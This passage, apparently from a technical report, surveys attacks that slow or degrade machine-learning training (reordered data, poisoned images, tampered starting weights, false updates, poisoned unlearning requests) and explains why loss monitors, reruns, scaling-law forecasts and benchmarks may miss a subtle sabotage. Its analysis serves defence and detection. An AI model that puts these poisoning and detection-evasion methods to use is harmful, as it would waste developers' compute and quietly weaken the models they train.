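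Tampering with the random choices made during training can also stop a small model from learning. In *Dropout Attacks*, Yuan, Oprea and Tan (2023) chose which parts of an image classifier to switch off during dropout, a standard training procedure, and this left accuracy at about chance. The order of the data is another of these random choices.

### Stopping and rewinding a run

The first protection against a sudden collapse works without any alarm. If the gradient g is longer than a limit c, clipping replaces it with

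g · c/‖g‖

where ‖g‖ is the gradient's length. In the one-weight example with a learning rate of 2.5, a limit of 1 prevents the explosion. The weight moves from 1 to −1.5, back to 1, and so on forever. It never settles, because clipping limits the size of each step but doesn't correct the learning rate. The largest K2-Horizon run clipped about 1.5% of steps in its first phase and 0.5% in its second, and it still had 376 spikes.

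An alarm has to distinguish a spike that will pass from one that won't. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on an earlier model from the same institute, describes a monitor that restarts training only if the loss stays above one threshold throughout a window of steps and exceeds a second, higher threshold. If the loss meets only a looser test, the monitor notifies the engineers. The K2-Horizon team used the same design and checked the loss every 30 minutes. In the first phase of its largest run, half of the spikes that remained in the final training history lasted four steps or fewer, and restarting for each of these would have wasted time. The gradient norm gave little advance warning because it rose only in the last ten steps before a spike.

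If the loss stays high, the engineers roll back to an earlier checkpoint. In one case the loss began to climb at step 84,114, rising from about 0.9 to 5.4. The K2 Team abandoned that attempt at step 84,547 and resumed from step 82,001, and the second attempt passed the same point normally. The rollback discarded about 2,500 steps, or 0.6% of the planned run, and the deepest rollback in this run discarded less than 1%.

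The engineers then decide what to do with the suspect batches. PaLM's team skipped them. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on a 300-billion-parameter model called Ling, describes a gentler method in which the training program skips the affected update and mixes its data back into later batches at random. If the spike persists, the program lowers the learning rate. Reusing the data saves useful text when the data are harmless, but it would also put poisoned text back into training.

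Finally, the engineers resume training and check whether it gets past the point of failure. These routines work whether or not anyone has identified the cause. An attack that causes a sudden collapse is therefore the easiest kind to notice and often the easiest to undo. The team behind the largest K2-Horizon run carried out 40 rollbacks, and an attacker who caused one temporary collapse would have added one more.

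### When going back doesn't help

A rollback restores the model but leaves the data, the software and the machines as they were, so a malicious worker can send the same bad update again. The DeepSeek engineers found that spikes came back after simple rollbacks, so they capped extreme values inside the experts. After a spike, they also had the router use slightly older weights for a while, which made training about 20% slower during those periods.

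The K2 Team had similar trouble near step 199,555, where the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run resumed from step 199,500 and soon failed again. Across ten restarts, six attempts reached step 199,538, and five of them had a spike within the next few steps. Restarting from step 196,000 got the run past this point, but new spikes appeared several hundred steps later. The run then restarted from step 200,500 more than forty times before a rollback to step 200,000 got it past the problem. The team had deliberately set no limit on how often the monitor could restart from the same checkpoint, so that repeated failures would show an engineer which checkpoint to distrust.

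Recovery also depends on knowing when the problem began. The K2-V2 monitor returns to the latest checkpoint before the spike, which it treats as "known-good". This is safe only if nothing was wrong before the loss rose. In Pang, Yang and colleagues' attack, the harmful preparation lasted 1,000 steps. With a checkpoint every 250 steps, the latest one would contain the prepared weights, and replaying the same batch would ruin the model again. Skipping the batch might help, but the researchers did not test recovery.

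Accidental faults can stay hidden in the same way. The Step engineers saw the outputs of a few experts grow explosively while the training loss hardly changed. A team that watched only the loss would have kept saving checkpoints that already contained the fault. The engineers recommend comparing the largest expert output in each layer with the median to catch it.

If engineers can't find the cause of a collapse, they may have to use more cautious training settings. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports that its chemistry models never recovered on their own from spikes in the loss. A much lower learning rate prevented the spikes, but training took longer and ended with a higher loss.

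## Slowing a run and raising its cost

The chemistry models became stable only with slower training. An attacker may also want to slow training, and can do so by making each step take longer or by making the model learn less from each step.

### Longer steps and weaker steps

Time to target is the amount of training a model needs to reach a chosen loss or accuracy. In hours, it is

time to target = steps needed × time per step

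A run of 100,000 steps at 20 seconds each takes about 23 days. If each step takes 10% longer, or the model needs 10% more steps, the run takes about 25.5 days. If both happen, it takes 28 days. The cost of the computers grows in proportion to the length of the run.

Longer steps usually come from the machines or the software. When workers average their gradients at every step, they all wait for the slowest, so if one worker in a thousand takes 20% longer, every step can take about 20% longer. Weaker steps come from bad data, badly ordered data, bad starting weights or false updates, and they are why Bouaziz and colleagues' poisoned network needed extra passes with Adam.

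How much an attack slows training depends heavily on the performance target. A model improves quickly at first and then more and more slowly, so the same attack may add almost no time to reaching an easy target but a great deal to reaching a hard one. If the attacked model never reaches the target, the time is infinite.

### The same examples in a harmful order

Shumailov and colleagues slowed training, and in some cases stopped it, by changing only the order in which the examples arrived.

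A model with one weight and two batches is enough to show why order matters. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of the two batches at the starting weight θ₀, and let h₁ and h₂ be their curvatures. Training on one batch moves the weight, which changes the other batch's gradient in proportion to its curvature. After both steps the weight is approximately:

batch 1 first: θ₀ − η(g₁ + g₂) + η²h₂g₁

batch 2 first: θ₀ − η(g₁ + g₂) + η²h₁g₂

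Only the last term depends on the order of the batches. For example, if the weight starts at 1, the learning rate is 0.1, and batches 1 and 2 have gradients of −1 and 3 and curvatures of 1 and 3, the other terms sum to 0.8. The weight ends at 0.77 if batch 1 comes first and at 0.83 if batch 2 does. A learning rate ten times smaller would make this gap a hundred times smaller.

In a longer stretch of training, every pair of batches adds a term of this kind:

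η² Σ Hⱼgₖ, summed over all pairs in which batch k comes before batch j

H generalizes curvature to many weights. The attacker looks for an order in which this sum counteracts the progress made by the ordinary gradients. The formula omits terms in η³ and higher powers, which grow large over many steps, so it is more useful for explaining the effect than for predicting its size.

Finding the best order from the formula would take too much computation. Shumailov and colleagues sorted the data by loss instead, because examples that a model gets badly wrong tend to have large gradients. For a model with one weight and gradients that follow a bell curve, they prove that a sorted order makes the order-dependent term larger on average if

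σ/μ ≥ √π · (M/m − 1)

where μ is the average gradient, σ is the spread of the gradients around it, and M and m are the largest and smallest curvatures. If the largest curvature is 1.5 times the smallest, the spread has to be at least 0.89 times the average gradient.

The spread depends on what the attacker can rearrange. Averaging B random examples into a batch divides the spread by √B, so random batches of 32 differ about a sixth as much as single examples do. An attacker who can only reorder finished batches therefore has much less spread to exploit than one who chooses the examples in each batch.

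### Results on two image datasets and one of news

The experiments covered both kinds of access. In some runs the attacker reordered whole batches without changing their contents, and in others it regrouped the examples, so that one batch could contain only easy images and another only hard ones. The datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and AGNews (news stories in four topics). The table gives test accuracy in percent with batches of 32, and the ranges cover four different orders.

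| Dataset | Random order | Examples regrouped | Fixed batches, reordered | Batches redrawn on each pass, then reordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.5 | 26.1–31.0 | 78.2–79.7 | 89.4–90.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.6 | 18.0–31.4 | 51.5–54.0 | 72.4–74.9 |
| AGNews | 90.9 | 56.5–89.2 | 90.4–91.8 | 90.1–91.0 |

Regrouping the examples harmed the image networks more than the table shows, because the table gives only the best result from each run. For these networks, that result came during the first pass, while the attacker was still only recording the data. In almost all later passes, their accuracy was close to chance (10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100). On AGNews, the damage ranged from under two points to 34, depending on the order.

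The evidence that reordering whole batches harms training is much weaker. The image networks lost between 11 and 24 points of accuracy when the attacker reordered a fixed set of batches, but those runs also repeated identical images on every pass, without the fresh random crops and rotations that normally vary them. When the program drew new batches for each pass and the attacker then reordered them, accuracy fell by at most 1.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.2 on CIFAR-100. Each figure comes from a single run, and Shumailov and colleagues put the standard deviation on the image tasks at one to three points. Most of the larger drop therefore probably came from repeating the same batches and images. On AGNews, reordering had no clear effect with either fixed or new batches, and some reordered runs scored slightly higher than the normal one.

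Training accuracy did not reveal the damage. The CIFAR-10 networks trained on fixed, reordered batches classified more than 99% of their training images correctly, compared with 95.5% for the normal network, but they did worse on new images.

Another experiment comes closer to a pure slowdown. The attacker changed the data order in only the tenth of 100 passes through CIFAR-10, and the other 99 used a random order. The worst result came from batches that each contained a single class. A network can lower its loss on such a batch by predicting that class for everything, and then has to unlearn this on the next batch. Shumailov and colleagues report that the disturbance lowered performance for the rest of the run, more than 90 passes. With one of the orders based on loss, accuracy was still three points lower at the end. That is a large loss from interfering with 1% of the training, but it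 is also at the upper end of the normal variation they report. They don't say how many extra passes the network would have needed to catch up.

The CIFAR-10 runs used a much higher learning rate than is usual for Adam, and the order-dependent term grows with the square of the learning rate. The attacks also needed a sufficiently high learning rate to work. The weakness isn't limited to neural networks. A straight-line fit with only two parameters also circled the right answer without converging when its data arrived in order of error. Larger batches reduced these swings.

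The attacker doesn't need to know the model or have the data in advance. In the experiments, it trained its own small model on the batches as they passed and used that model to estimate which examples were hard. It does need control of something that delivers data to the training program, such as the sampling software, the storage system or the operating system. *Stealthy Energy Consumption-oriented Attacks on Training Stage in Deep Learning* (Chen and Li, 2023) calls the attack impractical because most training software shuffles the data by default. That objection applies to an attacker who can only rearrange a stored dataset, but Shumailov and colleagues' attacker may control the shuffling itself. A developer who commits to a random order in advance can check whether the run followed it.

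Two features of language-model training should make the attack harder. The published version records the data during its first pass, but large language models are trained on most of their text only once or a few times. Their batches are also very large. If the examples in K2-Horizon's largest run were 8,192 tokens long, each batch would hold 4,096 of them, and random batches would differ only 1/64 as much as single examples. An attacker would therefore gain little by reordering whole batches. Regrouping the examples would avoid that limit, but the experiments on small classifiers can't show how much harm it would do at this scale.

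### Images that are hard to learn from

Chen and Li slightly altered some training images, rather than reordering them, so that a trained network became unsure about them but still classified them correctly. They expected images without clear features to make a new network train for longer. Their attacker gives the victim the poisoned dataset and changes nothing else.

The tests used CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and replaced 2%, 10% or 18% of the training images. Final accuracy fell by less than one point. The paper's summary says that training costs rose by as much as 88%, but that figure depends on the choice of target. For a ResNet-50 network with 18% of the CIFAR-10 images poisoned, the number of passes changed as follows:

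| Target accuracy | Change in passes needed |
|---|---|
| 86% | +25% |
| 87% | −6% |
| 88% | +38% |
| 89% | +88% |
| 90% | +69% |
| 91% | +42% |
| 92% | +48% |
| 93% | +22% |

The changes that Chen and Li report for this network at the 89% target are all multiples of 6.25%, which suggests that the clean network needed 16 passes. The headline result would then be 14 extra passes.

The most extreme result came from SVHN. With 18% of the images poisoned, one network needed almost 11 times as many passes as usual to reach 94% accuracy, but slightly fewer than usual to reach 93%. The clean network's best accuracy was 94.36%, and when the target is that close to the best accuracy, a small loss of quality causes a very long delay.

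Chen and Li also tested early stopping, a common rule that ends training when accuracy hasn't improved for a set number of passes. Training then ranged from 13% shorter to 50% longer, and more poison didn't always mean more delay. Their tables give one figure per case and no spread between repeated runs, so ordinary variation may explain some of the results. Training was longer in most cases, so some real slowdown is likely, but its size is uncertain.

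Despite the paper's title, Chen and Li counted passes and did not measure energy. For networks like these, energy use should rise with the number of passes, since each pass takes about the same amount of computation.

### Starting weights that hold a network back

An attacker can also sabotage a run before the first training step. Grosse, Trost and colleagues (2019), in *On the security relevance of weights in deep learning*, rearranged a network's random starting weights. The values themselves stayed the same, so their average and spread looked normal. But in the networks they studied, a unit outputs zero whenever its weighted input is negative, and the new arrangement put the negative weights where they would make many units output zero at once. Those units then learn little or nothing.

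The team trained each network with 50 different random seeds. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, accuracy fell from over 90% to just above 50%, and the networks took around 50 more epochs to reach their best result. With a milder rearrangement, most networks reached normal accuracy but took longer.

Convolutional networks, a type designed for images, also lost accuracy on CIFAR-10, falling from 65% to about 50% or lower. But most of them reached their best accuracy sooner than normal, because they had hardly learned anything. Time to best accuracy can therefore make a failed run look fast, and measuring time to a fixed target accuracy avoids this.

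The attacker needs access to the code that sets the starting weights, for example through a compromised software library. The remedy is to draw new weights and start again, which wastes little computation if engineers find the cause early. Going back to a checkpoint doesn't help, because every checkpoint comes after the fault. Engineers may not suspect the starting weights. Grosse and colleagues looked at 115 questions about failing networks on programming websites and found only four whose answers could have exposed the attack. Hugging Face's restart after a trillion tokens shows that even an accidental fault in the starting weights can stay hidden for a long time. Grosse and colleagues tested only small networks, none of them transformers, so their figures don't carry over to language models.

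### Computation that grows with the data

None of the attacks on data, order or starting weights described so far slows an individual step. Data can slow a step only if the amount of computation depends on what the data contain.

3D Gaussian splatting builds a model of a scene from photographs, using a cloud of small coloured blobs called Gaussians. During training, the program adds blobs where the scene needs more detail and removes those that have become almost transparent. A leafy tree needs many more blobs than a plain wall, so the training time and memory depend on the pictures.

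In *Poison-splat*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made the photographs less smooth, and the program added blobs to reproduce the false detail. The table covers the scenes in their main results.

| Change to the photographs | Training time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| Small, at most 16 of 255 brightness levels per pixel | 1.05 to 2.03 times normal | 1.1 to 8.9 times normal |
| Unlimited | 1.8 to 5.0 times normal | 2.6 to 22 times normal |

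Small changes to the training pictures increased a scene of a room from 1.5 million blobs to 7.1 million. Its training time rose from 25 to 48 minutes and its peak memory from 12 to 46 gigabytes. Many graphics cards have only 24 gigabytes, so the job would crash on them instead of slowing down. The poisoned pictures also slowed a splatting program that the attackers had not designed them for, though small changes added only 7% to 88% to its training time.

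These slowdowns are large and consistent, but the attacker was able to alter every photograph. That is realistic for a company that builds 3D models from customers' uploads. The obvious defence, capping the number of blobs, limits the slowdown but also spoils the result, because the program has no way to separate real detail from false.

Deleting someone's data from a trained model can have the same weakness. Privacy laws in some places give people a right to have their data erased, and this may extend to models that learned from the data. Retraining without the data is slow, so some methods make a quick approximate correction instead. One method, for linear models, tracks an upper bound on the error accumulated from these corrections and retrains from scratch when the bound gets too high. Full retraining takes about a thousand times as long as a correction.

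*Hard to Forget* (Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld, 2022) showed that users could trigger these retrainings on purpose by contributing slightly altered examples and later asking for their removal. Each of these removals uses up more of the error allowance than a normal one.

| Dataset | Normal deletions before a full retraining | Poisoned deletions before a full retraining | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
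| MNIST, all digits | 71.6 | 18.5 | 74% |
| MNIST, digits 3 and 8 | 132 | 8.15 | 94% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 119 | 38.9 | 67% |
| Movements recorded by phone sensors | 42.2 | 8.95 | 79% |

For the digits 3 and 8, the average computation per deletion would rise about 13-fold if one retraining takes exactly as much computation as a thousand corrections. The models were almost as accurate as before, so accuracy tests wouldn't reveal the problem. The attack worked about as well when the attacker had only similar data instead of the real training set.

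All of this concerns logistic regression, and the attack slows the maintenance of a finished model, not its original training. Marchant and colleagues point out that the attack can't slow deletion methods whose running time doesn't depend on the data.

### A fixed cost per token

Lu, Zhang and colleagues observe that most machine-learning models do nearly the same amount of computation whatever data they receive. Standard language-model pre-training works this way. Before the run starts, the developer sets the size of the model, the length of each passage and the number of tokens in a batch. A common rule of thumb for the total computation C is

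C ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

with C in arithmetic operations. For mixture-of-experts models, only the weights that each token uses count. A model with a billion weights and 20 billion training tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, whether the text is an encyclopaedia or gibberish. Poisoned text can waste part of a training step, but it can't make the arithmetic in that step grow as false detail does in a 3D scene. To make the steps longer, an attacker would have to interfere with the machines, the software or the workers.

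Attacks that make a finished model use more energy are a separate problem from attacks that raise the developer's training bill. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) describes tampering with training so that the resulting model uses more energy and time on every input it later receives. A survey, *Energy-Latency Attacks* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025), lists six attacks that take place during training. All of them except Chen and Li's aim to make the finished model more expensive to run.

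### Turning lost compute into a higher loss

In a run with a fixed token budget, weaker steps lead to a worse model instead of a delay. Scaling laws give a way to estimate how much worse. These are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that relate a model's final loss to the compute used to train it. A simple one is

L = E + A · C^(−α)

L is the final loss and C is the compute. E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute would remove, because text is never fully predictable. The rest, A · C^(−α), is the reducible loss. The exponent α sets how quickly the reducible loss falls as compute grows.

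Suppose that an attack wastes a fraction f of the compute, so the run learns only as much as a clean run with (1 − f)C. The reducible loss is then multiplied by

(1 − f)^(−α)

With f = 0.1 and an illustrative α of 0.05, this is 0.9^(−0.05), or about 1.005, so losing a tenth of the compute raises the reducible loss by about 0.5%. The next table compares this with the case where the developer keeps training until the model reaches the original loss.

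| Effective compute lost | Extra compute needed to reach the original loss | Rise in reducible loss if the budget is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 11% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 33% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 100% | 3.5% |

If the clean model's loss would have been 2.7, of which 1.7 is irreducible, losing 10% of the compute raises it to about 2.705. Ordinary differences between runs could easily hide that increase. In the same example, a perplexity 1% too high is equivalent to losing about 18% of the compute. When α is small, wasting a lot of compute raises the loss only slightly. With an α of 0.1, losing 10% of the compute would raise the reducible loss by about 1.1%, twice as much as in this example.

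The estimate assumes that the attack has the same effect as a smaller training budget and no other effect. Poison may also pull the weights towards a worse solution, in which case extra training on the same mixture might never close the gap. The attacked run would also follow a learning-rate schedule designed for the full budget, which may not suit a model that is learning more slowly. Loss is an average over all text, so the same rise in loss can come with different drops in particular abilities.

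None of the studies described here set out to slow the pre-training of a large language model. Shumailov and colleagues' main language test used a small classifier for news stories. Chen and Li's attack, the only one in Brachemi Meftah and colleagues' table that targets training time, used images. The closest evidence comes from Halder and colleagues' matched pairs of language models, in which the poison replaced some of the clean text. By the formula above, at a poison rate of 10%, the missing text alone would raise the reducible loss by roughly 0.5%, so damage well beyond that would have to come from the poison itself.

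## Why a degraded or slowed run is hard to recognise

A developer training one very large model doesn't have a matching model trained on clean data to compare it with, as Halder and colleagues had. If the run ends with a loss of, say, 2.705, the developer can't check whether clean data would have given 2.700.

Even a developer who could afford to train the model again might not find out whether something went wrong the first time. If the developer doesn't know where the poison is in the corpus, the second model learns from it too. Both runs then end with about the same loss, and the developer may wrongly conclude that the first run was fine. Repeating a run exposes only faults that don't recur, such as errors from one bad chip.

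It is also hard to repeat a run exactly, because computers round numbers and the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. The coarse format bfloat16, for example, has no values between 512 and 516. Adding 1.5 to 512 therefore gives 512, and adding another 1.5 still gives 512, but adding the two small numbers first gives 515, which rounds to 516. More precise formats have the same problem on a smaller scale. Chips working in parallel don't always add numbers in the same order, so two runs with identical settings can gradually diverge.

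In *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026), a study of optimizers, such reruns differed by up to 0.0029 in loss. Benchmark scores can differ more. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) retrained a public 150-million-parameter model with its original random seed. The new model's average benchmark score was 1.3 standard deviations from the original's, about the gap expected between runs with different seeds. The researchers had to reconstruct the training settings, so rounding may not explain the whole gap.

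### How much honest runs differ

The seed determines a run's random choices, mainly the starting weights and the order of the data. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports five training runs of a 300-million-parameter model on 200 million tokens, with both changed between runs. The standard deviation of the final loss was about 0.008. It was 0.0076 when only the starting weights changed and 0.0072 when only the data order changed, so either change alone was enough to produce most of the variation. Five runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, with an error of about a third.

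The figures are similar for other small models. *SPICE* (2026) cites a study of 134-million-parameter models in which the standard deviation over four seeds was at most 0.011. The ratios reported in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) imply that the training losses of 124-million-parameter models with different seeds differed by 0.011 to 0.016 on average.

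For larger models, the available figures are mostly benchmark scores. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) gives results for a 3-billion-parameter model trained with three seeds. The three runs averaged 54.0, 54.3 and 54.5 over many tasks, but their scores on BLiMP, a grammar test, spanned 1.6 points. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), three runs of a 1.6-billion-parameter model shared the first 90% of training and then continued on different data. Their average scores differed by at most 0.2 points, but their scores on one set of common-sense questions ranged from 63.1 to 64.8. Full repeats would probably have differed more.

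Researchers rarely repeat runs even for models of roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) calls repeats with independent seeds "uncommon at this scale", though it used three seeds for most of its own settings. In one setting, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained normally with two seeds and diverged with the third, so a run can fail by chance.

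*Signal and Noise* (2025), a study of language-model evaluation, describes measuring the effect of random seeds as too expensive for large models and proposes using the variation among a run's last few checkpoints instead. This variation shows how much scores fluctuate late in training, but it doesn't reveal a fault that has lowered the scores of all those checkpoints equally.

### How many runs a fair test needs

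Suppose a developer suspects one data source and can afford to train several models with it and several without it. By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance of seeing a difference that isn't there (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of finding a real one (the power). The number of runs needed on each side is about

n ≈ 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · (σ/δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs, and δ is the true difference in loss. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. If the difference equals one standard deviation, then

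n ≈ 2 × 7.84 × 1 ≈ 15.7

or 16 runs on each side and 32 in all. The next table assumes a standard deviation of 0.01, close to the measurements for small models.

| True rise in loss | Runs needed on each side |
|---|---|
| 0.005 | 63 |
| 0.01 | 16 |
| 0.02 | 4 |
| 0.04 | 1 |

The last row applies only if the developer already knows the standard deviation, because one run on each side isn't enough to estimate it. In the earlier scaling-law example, wasting 10% of the compute raised the loss by about 0.005. A rise of 0.04 corresponds to wasting more than half the compute. Comparing one suspect run with one clean run could therefore fail to detect that a large part of the compute budget was wasted.

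Very large models may vary less between repeated runs than small ones, which would make the test more sensitive, but nobody has published enough repeats of a frontier-scale run to find out.

Using the same seeds on both sides of a comparison can also help, because some of the random variation then cancels. In *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?*, three seeds were enough to rule out an improvement of more than 0.0025 between two versions of a training method at 3.1 billion parameters. But the developer still needs a suspected cause to test and the money for the extra runs.

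### Innocent causes of a worse model

A real shortfall in quality may come from a poor choice of settings, which is a common cause, rather than from an attacker. *Straight to Zero* (2025) describes 111-million-parameter models trained five times at each of several learning rates. The final losses at each rate hardly varied, except when the highest rate was held constant. Some of those runs had loss spikes from which they never fully recovered and ended with a clearly higher loss than others with the same settings.

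Choices about data can do far more damage. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), a 520-million-parameter model had an average loss of about 0.85 when its data were repeated 8 times and 1.37 at 16 times. The higher count was worse with all twelve seeds. An ordinary mistake about how often to reuse data can therefore raise the loss by about 50 times the standard deviation between small runs.

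Software bugs can also go unnoticed for a long time, as Hugging Face found when it restarted a run after a trillion tokens.

Faulty hardware is harder to rule out. In silent data corruption, a chip returns a wrong result without raising an error. The effect depends on which bit is wrong. In bfloat16, flipping the last bit of 1 gives about 1.008, which would hardly affect training, while flipping the highest bit of its exponent gives infinity.

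Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, ran the same training on healthy machines and on faulty ones that a cloud provider had taken out of service. They forced both to calculate in the same order, so that any difference had to come from the fault. Most errors in the gradients were small, but some models still ended up with different weights, and some runs had loss spikes.

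*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) examined the effects of silent data corruption on language models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Some faults looked like harmless numerical noise, while others caused spikes, divergence or stalled progress. False gradients from a malicious worker could produce the same symptoms.

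The amount of corruption matters too. *TrainSDC* (2026) corrupted values while training a Llama and a Qwen model. With 100,000 corrupted values, unprotected training diverged. The paper's protective method prevented this, but final perplexity was still about 0.17 higher than without faults.

Hardware fails often in large training runs. According to Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models, the training of a 405-billion-parameter model on up to 16,384 chips stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or nearly eight times a day. Meta attributed about 78% of these interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems and six of them to silent data corruption, a count that includes only the cases engineers found. In its 2023 report on its first Gemini models, Google said it expected silent data corruption to affect training every week or two.

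### Slower steps and weaker steps

These interruptions lengthen a run, and the training steps also vary in speed. Meta found that Llama 3's training speed changed by 1% to 2% with the time of day because the chips slowed in the midday heat.

Still, a developer can detect longer steps much more easily than a slightly worse model. A single run contains hundreds of thousands of steps, and the software can time each one. If step times vary independently by 5% around their average, an average over 1,000 steps has a standard error of about 0.16%. A lasting 1% slowdown that began partway through would then stand out, as long as the developer compared similar times of day. To detect a slowdown present from the first step, the developer would need to know how fast the same job ran on another cluster or with other software.

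Measuring step times can't detect steps that take the normal time but teach the model less. The only sign of them is a loss that falls more slowly than it should, so the developer again needs to know what loss to expect.

### Predicting the loss from smaller runs

Developers can estimate the expected loss with the scaling law used earlier, L = E + A · C^(−α). They fit its three constants to the results of small models and use the curve to predict the loss of the large one. This can work well. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-4.

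However, small errors in the fit grow when the developer extends the curve. Suppose the largest small run has a loss of 3.11, of which 1.7 is irreducible, and the main run will use 1,000 times as much compute. With α = 0.05, the predicted loss is

1.7 + 1.41 × 1000^(−0.05) ≈ 2.70

With α = 0.048, it is about 2.71. The difference is 0.014 before rounding, nearly three times the effect of wasting 10% of the compute.

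Ordinary variation between seeds can produce an error of this size. If the developer estimates α from two small runs that differ a hundredfold in compute, and each loss has a standard deviation of 0.01, the standard error of α is about 0.002. The error would be smaller with more small runs and larger if the developer also had to estimate E.

Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), a company's account of its own training method, reports losses of 0.246, 0.222, 0.202 and 0.194 bits per byte on a set of private code for four models, each trained with about ten times as much compute as the one before. A curve fitted exactly to the first three results predicts 0.185 for the fourth. The measured loss was about 5% higher, though nothing suggests an attack. Three points give only a crude fit, and the compute may not have risen by exactly ten times, so a careful forecast could do better.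 But even without an attack, a run's loss can differ from a simple forecast by much more than a subtle attack would raise it.

Poison can also affect the forecast. Developers often train the small models on data from the same corpus as the main run. If that corpus contains poison, the small models learn from it too, and the curve fitted to their results already includes some of the damage. The main run may then match the forecast but still perform worse than it would have on clean data.

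A forecast based on small runs can also be too pessimistic. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that some improvements to training do little for small models but a lot for large ones. In his made-up example, a change saves 10% in a small run and makes a run with 100,000 times as much compute four times as efficient. A large run with such an improvement should beat the forecast. If it only matches the forecast, something may have gone wrong, but the result would look normal to the developer.

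### A baseline that moves

Developers can also compare a new model with their earlier ones. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the loss (log-perplexity) of 13 OpenAI base models on a fixed set of the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed these results for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

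Suppose a new model arrives three months after the last one. Its loss should be about 0.006 lower on the old trend and about 0.039 lower on the new trend. A drop of 0.02 would beat the old trend but fall short of the new one. Developers could easily mistake an attack that raised the loss by 0.02 for a quarter of slower research progress.

People disagree about what caused the acceleration. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then made the delayed progress all at once. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports a concern that the graph's shape comes from OpenAI's method of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the test set is small. If gw is right, the new trend may not last, and a developer who extended it would expect too much of the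 next model.

Changes in data also move the baseline. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with public data and methods from each year between 2019 and 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Comparisons between companies are even less precise. Magic says it matched a leading open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, with about a fiftieth of the compute. A 10% waste of compute would be hard to detect against a difference that large.

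Developers also can't use pre-training loss to detect damage done later. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss useful for forecasting a model's strength after pre-training, but notes that it doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Developers need other tests to detect damage at that stage.

### Whether benchmarks would reveal sabotage

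Banerjee and Aarne expect performance monitoring and benchmarks to reveal sabotage fairly easily. Their argument is strongest when someone damages a model partway through a run, because the developer can compare the damaged model with earlier checkpoints. If the poison was present from the start, the developer has no clean checkpoint to compare against.

Imprecise tests also make a degraded run hard to recognise. If a model gets about half the questions right on a 1,000-question benchmark, its score has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points from the choice of questions alone. Scores also vary between training runs, and *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, found that this variation was roughly twice as large as the sampling error. The team had been treating small differences between training methods as real without checking how much results varied when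 the same method was repeated.

An average over many benchmarks varies less between runs than a score on one benchmark. A one-point drop on BLiMP would fall within the spread of the three 3-billion-parameter runs, but a one-point drop in their overall average would be twice the spread of that average. A developer who knew what average to expect could therefore detect quite a small decline. If the developer didn't know, gains from better training methods could hide the decline.

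Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) report in *(A)iSpy* that malicious code inside the training software can disrupt a run, and that the malware scanners they tried did not flag it.

Some damage may not lower ordinary test scores at all. He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Deferred Poisoning*, altered training images so that a classifier would work normally on clean images but fail when an image changed slightly. The principle is curvature again, this time in the inputs instead of the weights. Near an image where the loss is flat, a small change h to the image raises the loss by about

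½ · H · h²

where H is the curvature. With h = 0.1, the rise is 0.005 if H is 1 and 0.5 if H is 100. The loss on the unchanged image can be the same in both cases, so a test on clean images can't tell the two models apart.

The results were mixed. On TinyImageNet, a ResNet-18 network kept its accuracy of 72%, but the smallest change that fooled it shrank from 0.28% of the image's overall size to 0.09%. On CIFAR-10, the poison lowered ordinary accuracy too:

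| Network | Clean images, normal training | Clean images, poisoned training | Noisy images, normal training | Noisy images, poisoned training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 89% | 75% | 80% | 45% |
| ResNet-18 | 81% | 76% | 60% | 41% |
| ResNet-50 | 78% | 73% | 63% | 37% |

A developer who knew that VGG16 normally reaches 89% accuracy would notice a score of 75%. The attack stayed hidden from ordinary tests only on TinyImageNet, where accuracy fell by at most one point. The attacker had access to the whole training set, and the experiments covered only image classifiers, so they don't show that anyone could carry out this attack on a language model.

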